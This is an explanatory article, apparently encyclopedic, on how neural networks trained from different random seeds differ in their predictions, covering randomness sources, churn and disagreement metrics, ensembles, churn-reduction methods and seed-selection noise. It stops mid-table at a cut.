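# Functional diversity of neural networks trained from different random seeds

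## What it means for two trained networks to differ

Two neural networks trained with the same design, data and settings usually score almost identically on a test, but they give different answers on some individual inputs. Research on the functional diversity of neural networks examines whether two networks with the same score are the same predictor. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters in practice with the example of medical software, where a model that detects a disease should not change a patient's diagnosis merely because someone ran the training again.

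### Networks and the randomness in their training

A neural network is a function made of a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, adds some constants, and passes every result through a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in the tables and the constants are the network's weights. A classifier's last layer gives one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

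The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the correct answers. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. Engineers then measure accuracy on a held-out test set, whose examples come from the same source as the training data but were kept out of training. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that is used throughout this literature, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

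Chance enters this process at several points. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, listed five:

- The program draws the starting weights at random, commonly from a bell curve centred on zero.
- It shuffles the training examples, often anew for each epoch (one full pass through the data).
- Data augmentation alters the examples at random, for instance by cropping a photograph or flipping it left to right.
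- Dropout and similar techniques set a random part of the network's internal outputs to zero during training, to reduce overfitting.
- Low-level arithmetic on the hardware can give slightly different results each time.

The random seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws, so it controls everything in this list except the arithmetic. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in its own order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues also report in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that the same seed produces a different sequence of random numbers on each of an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. They had to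 fix the order of every sum and rewrite the random number generator before others could replay their language model's training steps bit for bit on different machines. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds.

Two training runs can share a seed and still produce different networks because of differences in the arithmetic. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 five times with the same starting weights and the same sequence of training images. On a CPU, all five runs agreed on the label of every test image. On a GPU, the weights drifted apart within 100 steps, and pairs of finished networks disagreed on 3.7% of the test images. When the starting weights and image sequence were not held fixed either, they disagreed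 on about 8%.

Rounding errors have such large effects because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows (the difference between −0.0066514308 and −0.0066514313) and kept everything else the same. After three epochs, one network had 41.27% accuracy and the other had 30.85%. By the end of training, both had reached about 90%. Over many runs, these one-bit changes produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined.

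It is less clear which source matters most. When Summers and Dinneen varied one source at a time, pairs of networks gave different labels to between 10.5% and 10.7% of test images, whichever source they varied. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan found in *Deep Ensembles* (2019) that the starting weights matter more than the data order, and experiments by Bhojanapalli's group suggest the same. The length of training may explain part of the difference between these results. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), varying only the starting weights produced almost as much spread in accuracy as varying everything in networks trained for 64 epochs (a standard deviation of 0.158% against 0.160%). The gap was larger in networks trained for 4 epochs (0.38% against 0.45%).

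Researchers also differ on when in training randomness matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny disturbances early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this effect fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen still saw nearly full variation when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 epochs. The two tests are not quite alike, because Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on for the rest of the run.

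### Different weights, same function

Two networks that compute different functions must have different weights. The reverse does not hold, and the simplest counterexample needs only a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), whose output is a sum over its neurons:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, a constant bⱼ and an outgoing weight aⱼ, and σ is the nonlinear function. Reordering the neurons, each with all its own weights, only reorders the terms of the sum, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. For example, the two-neuron network f(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(−x) has weights (1, −1, 3, −1, 0, 2), listed as w, b, a for each neuron in turn. Swapping the neurons changes the list to (−1, 0, 2, 1, −1, 3), which differs in every position. Both lists give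 the same output at every x, such as 6 at x = 3.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), traces the symmetry of reordering neurons within a layer to work by Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and the total for a network with several hidden layers is the product of the counts for each layer. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) puts this total at 10^3498 for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons, compared with perhaps 10^82 atoms in the observable universe, and at 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

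ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry as well as a reordering one. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Some ReLU networks have further symmetries, which become more common as networks get deeper, according to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023).

Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of difference. Fort and colleagues found that the weight vectors of networks trained from different starting points are essentially orthogonal, much like two random directions. But we would expect the same result if both networks had learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. To tell these cases apart, researchers either match up the two networks' neurons before comparing weights or, more simply, compare the networks' outputs.

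### Measuring a difference in function

The most common measure counts conflicting labels. For classifiers f and g and a set of N inputs, disagreement is

D(f, g) = (1/N) Σₙ 1[f(xₙ) ≠ g(xₙ)]

where f(xₙ) is the label that f predicts for input xₙ, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Applied work often calls it churn, especially when g is a retrained version of f. The formula does not involve the correct answers, so it works on unlabelled inputs too.

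The two error rates limit how large D can be. Wherever the labels differ, at least one of the networks is wrong, so D cannot exceed the sum of the error rates. It also cannot fall below the difference between them, because the weaker network's surplus errors have to land on inputs that the stronger one gets right. Accurate networks therefore have less room to disagree, and a raw disagreement of 5% means something quite different at 70% accuracy than at 97%. To correct for this, Fort and colleagues divide by the error rate:

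normalised disagreement = D / (1 − a)

where a is the accuracy of one of the two networks. If the accuracies differ, the result depends on whose error rate one uses. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, describe a symmetric alternative that places D on a scale from its smallest to its largest possible value.

Counting labels ignores confidence. Suppose that one network gives two classes the probabilities 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. The labels conflict, though the networks hardly differ. Two other networks that give 99% and 55% to the same class agree on the label and differ a great deal. For a single input, with p and q as the two networks' lists of class probabilities, researchers use measures such as these and then average over inputs:

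total variation: TV(p, q) = ½ Σ꜀ |p꜀ − q꜀|

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σ꜀ p꜀ log(p꜀ / q꜀)

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two networks assign to any set of classes. It is 0.02 for the 51/49 pair and 0.44 for the 99/55 pair. KL divergence penalises confident disagreement much more heavily, because it grows without limit as q's probability for a class that is likely under p approaches zero. It also depends on the order of its arguments, and for the 99/55 pair it is 0.54 in one direction and 1.39 in the other (with natural logarithms). Many authors therefore prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each network's prediction with the average of the two and has the same value in either order.

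### Two classifiers with 90% accuracy

Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 1,000 inputs and each gets 100 wrong. If they give the same wrong answers on the same 100 inputs, their disagreement is 0%. If they never get the same input wrong, exactly one of them is right on 200 inputs, and their disagreement is 20%. Any value in between is possible.

Independent errors give a useful reference point. Suppose that an error by one network makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. The first is then right and the second wrong on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of inputs, and the reverse happens on another 9%. Both are wrong on 1%, where they disagree only if they choose different wrong labels. With two classes that cannot happen, and the total is 18%. With C classes and wrong answers spread evenly, it happens in (C − 2)/(C − 1) of those cases, which brings the total to 18.9% for ten classes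 and towards 19% for very many. For accuracies a and b the general formula, from Fort and colleagues, is

D = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Real networks disagree much less than they would if their errors were independent. The classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained on CIFAR-10 had almost exactly the accuracy of the example, 90.0%, and typically disagreed on 10.7% of test images. That is a normalised disagreement of 1.07, where independence would give 1.89. These figures imply that both networks misclassified between 47 and 93 of every 1,000 images, depending on how often they chose the same wrong label. Independence would give 10. The errors therefore overlap heavily, presumably because some photographs are hard for any network of this kind, but the networks are still far from identical.

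Accuracy would have been the same whether churn was 0% or 20%, because it measures how many errors a network makes but not which examples it gets wrong. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore conclude that churn needs to be measured separately. They also showed five networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, that all reached about 76% accuracy but gave visibly different predictions for individual pictures.

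### Inputs unlike the training data

An ordinary test set is in-distribution, meaning it comes from the same source as the training data. A network's score on it does not constrain how the network behaves on inputs that the source never produces. If every cow in a photograph collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, one network might sort the pictures by the shape of the animal and another by the colour of the ground. They could agree on every test image and still disagree about a cow on a beach. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well in-distribution.

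In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, the seed with the lowest word error rate on familiar recordings was the worst on Common Voice, a different collection. This is one reversal among a handful of seeds and could be due to chance, but it is at least a reason for caution about choosing a seed by its test score. Some properties also vary far more across seeds than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds in how often one can prove that small changes to an input leave the label unchanged. An earlier study of other networks found a standard deviation of 0.1% in ImageNet accuracy.

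### Posteriors, ensembles and calibration

If many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, why rely on one of them? Bayesian statistics offers a way to keep them all. One starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights θ that expresses what seems plausible before any data, and multiplies it by how probable each setting makes the observed answers:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × Πₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

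The result is the posterior. To predict, one averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability. For a deep network, doing this exactly takes far too much computation, if it is possible at all.

Ordinary training produces a point estimate, a single setting of the weights used in place of the whole posterior distribution. With a suitable loss, training is a search for the setting with the highest posterior probability. But even a perfect search would discard useful information about whether other plausible settings predict differently.

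A seed ensemble recovers some of that information at the price of more training. One trains M networks from different seeds and averages their probabilities:

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed averaging the predictions of networks trained from different seeds in 2017, and most papers call this a deep ensemble. If one network gives 90% to "cat" and another gives 90% to "dog", their average gives the two roughly equal probability, as it probably should. The formula resembles a Bayesian average over a few samples, but training is not guaranteed to reach solutions in proportion to their posterior probability.

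Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. Like accuracy, calibration is a property of averages, so two calibrated networks can differ on individual inputs as much as two equally accurate ones can. If the two earlier classifiers with 90% accuracy choose between only two classes and assign 90% confidence to every prediction, both are perfectly calibrated, whether they disagree on no inputs or on 20%. The average of their predictions may not be calibrated, however. If their errors never coincide, they are always right when they agree, but their average confidence on those inputs is still only 90%.

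## Disagreement between retrained image classifiers

The word "churn" comes from work on updating software products. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) considers a team that replaces a classifier in service with one trained on more data or better input features. It calls a prediction that changes from wrong to right a "win" and one that changes from right to wrong a "loss". If the two classifiers are equally accurate, there are as many wins as losses, so the update changes the product's behaviour without making it more accurate.

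Such changes can disorient users and disrupt other software that depends on the classifier's output. They also make real improvements harder to detect. Suppose the old classifier has 90% accuracy and the new one has 91%. In the best case, the new one keeps every correct answer and fixes errors on 1% of inputs. Churn is then 1%, every change is a win, and the team can establish the improvement by checking ten changed predictions by hand. In the worst case, the new classifier fixes all the old errors, on 10% of inputs, and makes new ones on another 9%. Churn is then 19%, and only 10 in every 19 changes are wins. Cormier and colleagues estimate that the team would have to check almost 1,000 changes in this case. That would still give only about a 50% chance of establishing the improvement, because at least 527 of 1,000 changes must be wins for the result to be statistically significant, and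 the expected number is 526. For a 95% chance, the team would need to check roughly 4,000.

New data and features cause part of the churn in that setting. Bhojanapalli and colleagues kept the data, model design and training settings fixed to measure how much churn comes from chance alone.

### Churn from chance alone

The study trained ten networks on each of five image collections, each time with new starting weights, data order and augmentation. Four collections were used to train ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. The fifth, a set of house number photographs called SVHN, was used to train LeNet5, a small, older design. The last two columns of the table split churn by whether the first network in each pair was right or wrong.

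| Data set | Accuracy (%) | Churn (%) | Normalised churn | Churn where first network is right (%) | Churn where first network is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 5.7 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 26.8 | 1.00 | 11.4 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 15.2 | 0.63 | 5.9 | 44.8 |
| iNaturalist | 61.0 | 27.0 | 0.69 | 9.5 | 54.3 |
| SVHN | 87.2 | 14.3 | 1.11 | 5.9 | 70.4 |

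Accuracy varied little between training runs. On ImageNet, its standard deviation was 0.11 percentage points, yet two networks gave different labels to more than one in seven images. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the share of images on which two networks disagreed (churn) was close to the error rate. Omid Madani and colleagues had already proposed estimating error from disagreement in 2004.

Most churn occurs on images that the first network gets wrong, but a good deal of it affects correct answers too. On ImageNet, the first network classifies 76% of the images correctly, and the second gets 5.9% of those wrong, which is 4.5% of all images. Since the networks are equally accurate, the second is right and the first wrong on another 4.5%. Together these cases account for 8.9 (summed before rounding) of the 15.2 points of churn, and on the remaining 6.3% of images both networks are wrong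 but give different answers. By the same calculation, pairs of different wrong answers account for only 0.8 of 5.7 points on CIFAR-10, presumably because a network has far fewer ways to be wrong with ten classes than with ImageNet's thousand.

How much of this churn comes from near-ties, where a tiny change in probability flips the label? Bhojanapalli's group define a network's confidence on an image, γ, as the gap between its highest and second-highest class probabilities. For networks with class probabilities p and q, they prove that

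churn ≤ P[ Σ꜀ |p꜀ − q꜀| > min(γₚ, γ_q) ]

where P is the share of images for which the condition in brackets holds. To see why, suppose that one network prefers "cat" to "dog" by at least γₚ and the other prefers "dog" to "cat" by at least γ_q. Their probabilities for these two classes must then differ by at least γₚ + γ_q in total. For example, if a network gives 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", a second network can prefer "dog" only if its probabilities differ from the first network's by at least 0.5 in total. Churn is therefore harder to produce where networks are confident, though two networks can still be confident in different labels.

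The researchers also compared probabilities to check whether near-ties fully explained the label disagreements. They rescaled each network's output so that its top class had the value 1, then took half the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' outputs. This measure is only 0.04 for the 51/49 pair of networks described earlier. It averaged 0.064 on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on ImageNet, which is more than the churn in both cases, so retraining changes the probabilities substantially. But the average includes images on which the labels agree, so it does not measure how close to a tie the networks were on the images where they disagreed.

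### New seeds, single bits and hardware

Summers and Dinneen tested whether a one-bit change has such a large effect in general by applying it to five network designs for CIFAR-10. When all sources of chance varied, pairs of networks of the same design disagreed on 4.8% to 20.1% of test images, depending on the design. The one-bit change alone produced a disagreement rate within 0.3 percentage points of this for every design. For a ResNet on ImageNet, the two rates were 20.6% and 20.7%.

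The exception was a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the one-bit change caused 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% when everything varied. In linear models, which have no hidden layers, one-bit changes had almost no effect on the loss and changed no test predictions. Their loss has a single lowest value that training reliably finds, and runs that start close together stay close together. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

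Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a weaker effect. Their five-run comparison on CIFAR-10, which used a 32-layer ResNet, also covered runs that shared only the image sequence or only the starting weights:

| What the runs shared | Churn on a CPU (%) | Churn on a GPU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image sequence only | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Starting weights only | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Both | 0.0 | 3.7 |

When runs shared neither, churn on the CPU was 8.0%. Rounding differences on the GPU therefore produced a little under half as much churn as a completely new run. In Summers and Dinneen's main experiment on CIFAR-10, rounding differences produced nearly as much churn as a completely new run (10.5% against 10.7%). Neither group tested the other's training recipe, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. Summers and Dinneen suggest that the strength of the instability depends partly on the network's design, its capacity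 and how much it overfits, which could also explain their MNIST result.

The effects of the different sources of churn are not additive. On the CPU, fixing the image sequence alone removed almost no churn, but fixing it in addition to the starting weights removed the remaining 5.7%. Any one source can make runs diverge, so the others can still cause churn when one is removed. It therefore makes little sense to attribute one percentage of churn to the starting weights and another to the data order.

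Hardware and software can also change a network's accuracy even when every seed is fixed. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reported 2,304 training runs of six networks, in groups of 16 with identical settings. One group consisted of WideResNets, a wider variant of the ResNet, trained on CIFAR-100 with fixed seeds, the same software and the same model of GPU. Their accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. This spread of 2.9 points was about as large as the widest spread for the same design without fixed seeds, which was 2.8 points.

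Rounding was only one of the causes. The training software can prepare images in several parallel processes, which may finish in a different order each time and change the data order even when the seed is fixed. The software also times several algorithms for the same operation when it first needs one, keeps the fastest, and may choose a different one in the next run. Users can switch off some of this behaviour, but doing so reduces speed, by around 15% for one widely used GPU library according to Summers and Dinneen. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% were unaware of or unsure about such variation between runs with fixed seeds.

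For the smallest networks in the study, seeds mattered much more than hardware. With free seeds, 4 of 16 runs of LeNet5 on MNIST finished below 20% accuracy, while the best reached 99.0%. With fixed seeds, the largest spread was 1.2 percentage points. LeNet5 was the only network for which a statistical test found a difference in variance between free and fixed seeds, although a test on 16 runs could easily miss a moderate difference in the other networks.

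Some results from Pham and colleagues imply a minimum level of disagreement, although they did not measure it directly. Among the WideResNet networks, one recognised 19 of 21 camels and another only 8, so the two disagreed about at least 11 camels. This was the largest gap found across 100 classes and 11 combinations of software, and a typical class varied much less. With so few pictures per class, some large gaps are bound to occur.

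### Reducing churn and what it costs

The inequality above suggests that widening the gap between a network's top two classes, or bringing the probabilities of separately trained networks closer together, would reduce churn, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried both methods.

To widen the gap, they added the entropy of the network's predictions to the loss:

(1 − α) × loss + α × H(p), where H(p) = −Σ꜀ p꜀ log p꜀

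Entropy is highest when all classes have equal probability and zero when one class has probability 1. Training with this penalty therefore pushes the network towards confident predictions, whether or not they are right.

To bring the probabilities closer together, they used co-distillation, in which two networks with different starting weights train side by side and pay a penalty for disagreeing:

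loss₁ + loss₂ + β × [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

After training, only one network from each pair is needed for deployment. The researchers measured churn between networks from separate pairs, which had never trained together, so the penalty did not apply directly to the disagreement they measured.

They also tested an older and more expensive method, ensemble distillation, which trains two networks and then trains a third to imitate their average. These are the results on ImageNet:

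| Method | Training cost | Accuracy (%) | Churn (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 76.0 | 15.22 | 3.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 1× | 76.4 | 14.92 | 6.2 |
| Ensemble distillation | 3× | 75.8 | 12.92 | 2.1 |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 76.7 | 11.45 | 2.4 |
| Co-distillation with entropy penalty | 2× | 76.6 | 11.05 | 3.9 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The entropy penalty raised this error by two thirds and reduced churn by only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10 the reduction was 0.13 points, less than the measurement's standard deviation. The researchers also reported each method at the setting that gave the least churn, which slightly favours all the remedies and makes such small reductions even less convincing.

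Co-distillation worked much better. Part of its benefit comes from higher accuracy, since networks that make fewer errors have fewer opportunities to disagree. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 76.6% while churn fell from 26.8% to 17.7%. But normalised churn also fell, from 1.00 to 0.76, so higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the drop in disagreement. Co-distillation requires twice as much training but no extra computation at prediction time.

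Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces disagreement further but takes more computation. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments on CIFAR-10, two single networks disagreed on 10.7% of images, two ensembles of five networks on 4.1%, and two ensembles of twenty on 2.0%. To reduce the computation, they also tried lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to zero five times in one training run and saving the network each time. Averaging the five saved networks' predictions brought disagreement down to 6.1% without extra training, although all five still have to process every new image.

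None of these methods uses the model that is already in service. Cormier and colleagues proposed to train the new classifier partly on the old one's predictions. For two classes with labels y of −1 and +1, and an old model with output f(x), the new training label is

- αf(x) + (1 − α)y where the old model was right, and
- εy where it was wrong.

Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1. A larger α keeps the new model closer to the old one, and a smaller ε weakens the pressure to correct the old model's mistakes. Suppressing too many changes also suppresses wins, and the method makes this trade-off explicit. Cormier's group tested it on support vector machines, random forests and a form of linear regression, but not on neural networks.

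### Shared errors across designs and training methods

One way to judge how much a new seed changes a classifier is to compare it with a change of network design. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, to ResNets and other later designs. For each pair, they counted how often both classifiers were right or both were wrong. This happened on an average of 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

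All 66 classifiers were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%. Their average accuracy was 75.6%, so if their errors were independent, all 66 would be right on about one image in a hundred million. Mania and colleagues regard the similarity between models as useful because it helps explain why researchers can reuse the same test set for years without overfitting to it.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret, since accurate classifiers agree often simply by being right. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses the term error consistency for agreement beyond this level, and points out that when accuracy is high, the few errors are much more informative than the many correct answers. A standard way to correct for chance is Cohen's kappa:

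κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors on exactly the same images. The figures from Mania's group and from Bhojanapalli's group are enough to calculate it for new designs and for new seeds:

| Comparison | Both right or both wrong | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new seed | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, 66 published classifiers | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
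| CIFAR-10, new seed | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 designs from an automated search | 0.975 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

On ImageNet, classifiers of different designs share fewer errors than two runs of the same design, but this difference does not appear on CIFAR-10. The 20 CIFAR-10 designs came from one search program and probably resemble each other more than AlexNet resembles a ResNet. These comparisons also draw on two studies with different training recipes, so a gap of a few hundredths means little.

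Unequal accuracy may explain some of the ImageNet gap. If one classifier is ten points more accurate than another, they can be both right or both wrong on at most 90% of images, however similar they are otherwise. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) partly addresses this problem by measuring how often the weaker of two classifiers is right where the stronger is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, this happened on fewer than 5% of images for 76% of the pairs and fewer than 9% for all of them. For two seeds of one design, the figure is the 4.5% calculated earlier. In most pairs, then, the weaker classifier was right on about as many of the stronger one's errors as a rerun with a new seed would have been, or fewer. However, the figure shrinks as the accuracy gap widens, so pairs with similar accuracy probably lie closer to 9%, where a new design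 would add up to twice as much diversity as a new seed.

Networks seem to differ more when their training methods or data sets differ than when only their random seeds do. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) combined the final-layer features of two networks (the numbers from which a network computes its class probabilities) and trained a linear classifier on them. Pairs that differed only in their starting weights gained less from this than pairs trained on different data sets. The best combination was a ResNet with a version of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. This fits the idea that networks trained in different ways learn partly different features. But CLIP was trained on far more data than an ImageNet classifier, and some of the gain may come from that, so a large gain from combining two networks does not directly measure how differently they classify.

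### New training data and a different training history

Researchers can also compare the effect of a new seed with that of a new sample of training data. Miller and Blume (2026) did this in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, using models that estimate a patient's risk from a short list of measurements. These models are much smaller than image classifiers and output a risk rather than a label. The researchers trained each model 100 times and, for each patient, recorded the width of the range that held the middle 95% of the risk estimates.

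For simulated patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, and a network with two hidden layers trained on 500 cases, the range was 13.7 percentage points wide when only the seed changed and 49.1 points wide when each run had a new sample of training cases. The seed's effect in this example was little more than a quarter of the sampling effect, although Miller and Blume call the two comparable. It is still large for an individual patient, especially as the accuracy of the networks that differed only in seed had a standard deviation of just 0.1 points.

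Logistic regression, a simpler model with a single best solution, gave the same estimate in every run when an exact optimiser trained it on fixed data. When it was trained on small random batches, as neural networks are, its estimates had a range of 8.3 points. Such training can stop near the best solution without reaching it, which could also explain some of the variation between neural networks.

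Retraining can change a patient's estimated risk without changing the treatment decision. In the simulation, it mostly changed decisions for patients near the treatment threshold. Miller and Blume also used records from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days, and set the threshold at about 7%. In these data, the neural networks' estimates varied most for patients at high risk. Two networks might give such a patient quite different estimates, but both would usually be well above the threshold.

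In the September 2026 preprint *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small networks on MNIST, with identical starting weights within each pair but a different task order. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same sequence, for 10,000 updates. Their average accuracies were 98.60% and 98.48%, and Mutlu reports that they disagreed on 2.74% of images. Because the task order differed, this figure does not estimate how much disagreement a new seed would produce.

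The 2.74% disagreement figure is also questionable because it is close to the maximum possible. Networks with error rates of 1.40% and 1.52% can disagree on at most 2.91% of the same images, and would disagree on 2.89% if their errors were independent. A disagreement of 2.74% would mean that the networks shared at most 17 errors per 10,000 images, although each made about 140 to 150. Mutlu's version of the experiment with rotated digits shows the same pattern, with 2.44% disagreement and a limit of 2.57%. By contrast, Summers and Dinneen's MNIST networks disagreed on only about a third as many images as their error rates allowed.

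Mutlu measured accuracy on the full test set and compared the networks' internal features on a balanced sample of 2,000 test images, but does not say which images the disagreement figure covers. If it covers the smaller sample, and that sample contains harder digits, the apparent lack of shared errors may be an artefact. If it covers the full test set, task order made the two networks' errors almost independent, and none of the seed experiments described above came close to that result.

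## Whether the disagreement is only noise

Training a classifier with a new seed changes many of its answers, but that doesn't make it better or worse. The seed may only randomly change which hard images the network gets right. If so, seeds are interchangeable on average, and the differences between their test scores depend on which images are in the test set. The evidence for this view is strong for ordinary image classifiers.

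### Lucky seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, took the spread between seeds as a warning. He trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a difference of 1.82 points. Computer vision researchers would often consider a gain that large worth publishing. Training for twice as long, with 500 seeds, raised the average to 90.70% but still left a range of 1.27 points. On ImageNet, Picard started from pretrained networks and ran 50 seeds for each of three models. Each model's best and worst seeds were 0.4 to 0.5 points apart.

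Picard points out that major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year. Even if nobody looks for a lucky seed on purpose, researchers collectively try many seeds, and reviewers tend to favour the best results. He also found that the spread across seeds stayed the same once training had converged, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve typically lie about 7.7 standard deviations apart, which would be 1.77 points here. The gap between Picard's best and worst seeds is therefore roughly as large as expected from that many seeds. But this doesn't show whether the best seed produced a better network or one that merely suited those 10,000 test images.

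In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 seeds for each length. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other.

After 4 epochs, the networks that did best on the first half also did better than average on the second, but after 64 epochs this advantage had almost vanished. The best quarter on the first half were then only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the single best network was no better than average.

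For a fully trained classifier of the kind Jordan studied, a search over seeds would raise the score on the images used for the search but barely raise it on new ones. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, recommended optimising the seed like any other training setting, such as the learning rate, but doing so would help little with such a classifier.

### Separating test-set noise from real differences

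Jordan also estimated how much networks differ in their true error, meaning their error rate over the whole source from which the test images come. Let εᵢ be the share of training runs that get test image i wrong. A network's test error is the average of n outcomes, one per image, each either right or wrong. Across runs, the variance of that average is

Var(test error) = (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ_{i≠j} Cov(i, j)

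The first sum is the variance that would result if errors on different images were independent. The second contains the covariances between images, which are positive if a network that gets image i wrong is also more likely to get image j wrong. A network that is better overall would tend to do better on many images, so real differences in quality appear in the second sum. Jordan proved that the average covariance over all pairs of test images is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error.

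After 64 epochs, the first sum alone predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The remainder corresponds to a standard deviation in true error of only 0.033 points. After 4 epochs, the first sum predicts 0.22 points, but the observed value was 0.56 and the estimate for true error was 0.52, so networks that have trained only briefly do differ in quality.

Individual images show the same pattern. Of the 60,000 fully trained networks, 36.2% were right about one photograph and 60.7% about another. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% would be right about both, and 21.83% were. Among roughly 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

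These results are consistent with the heavy overlap in errors described earlier. Two networks share many errors because the same images are hard for both. The earlier comparison treated all images as equally hard, whereas Jordan gives each image its own error rate. Once we know how hard each image is, a network's mistake on one image barely helps us predict its mistakes on others.

The result depends on suitable training settings. A learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest accuracy in Jordan's experiments. Doubling that rate raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true error grew fivefold. For a standard ImageNet classifier, Jordan's estimate of the standard deviation in true error was again about 0.03 points.

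### Disagreement as an estimate of error

If networks of equal quality differ mainly on hard images, the amount of disagreement should indicate how many hard images there are. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) had already found something close to this in *Distributional Generalization*. When they trained pairs of identical classifiers on separate training sets, the two agreed about as often as each was right.

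Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same relationship when both networks learned from the same data and differed only in their seeds. This is surprising, because two networks with error rate e can disagree on anything from 0 to 2e of the inputs. It is also useful, because it offers a way to estimate a classifier's error without any labels. These are their averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

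| What differed between runs | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
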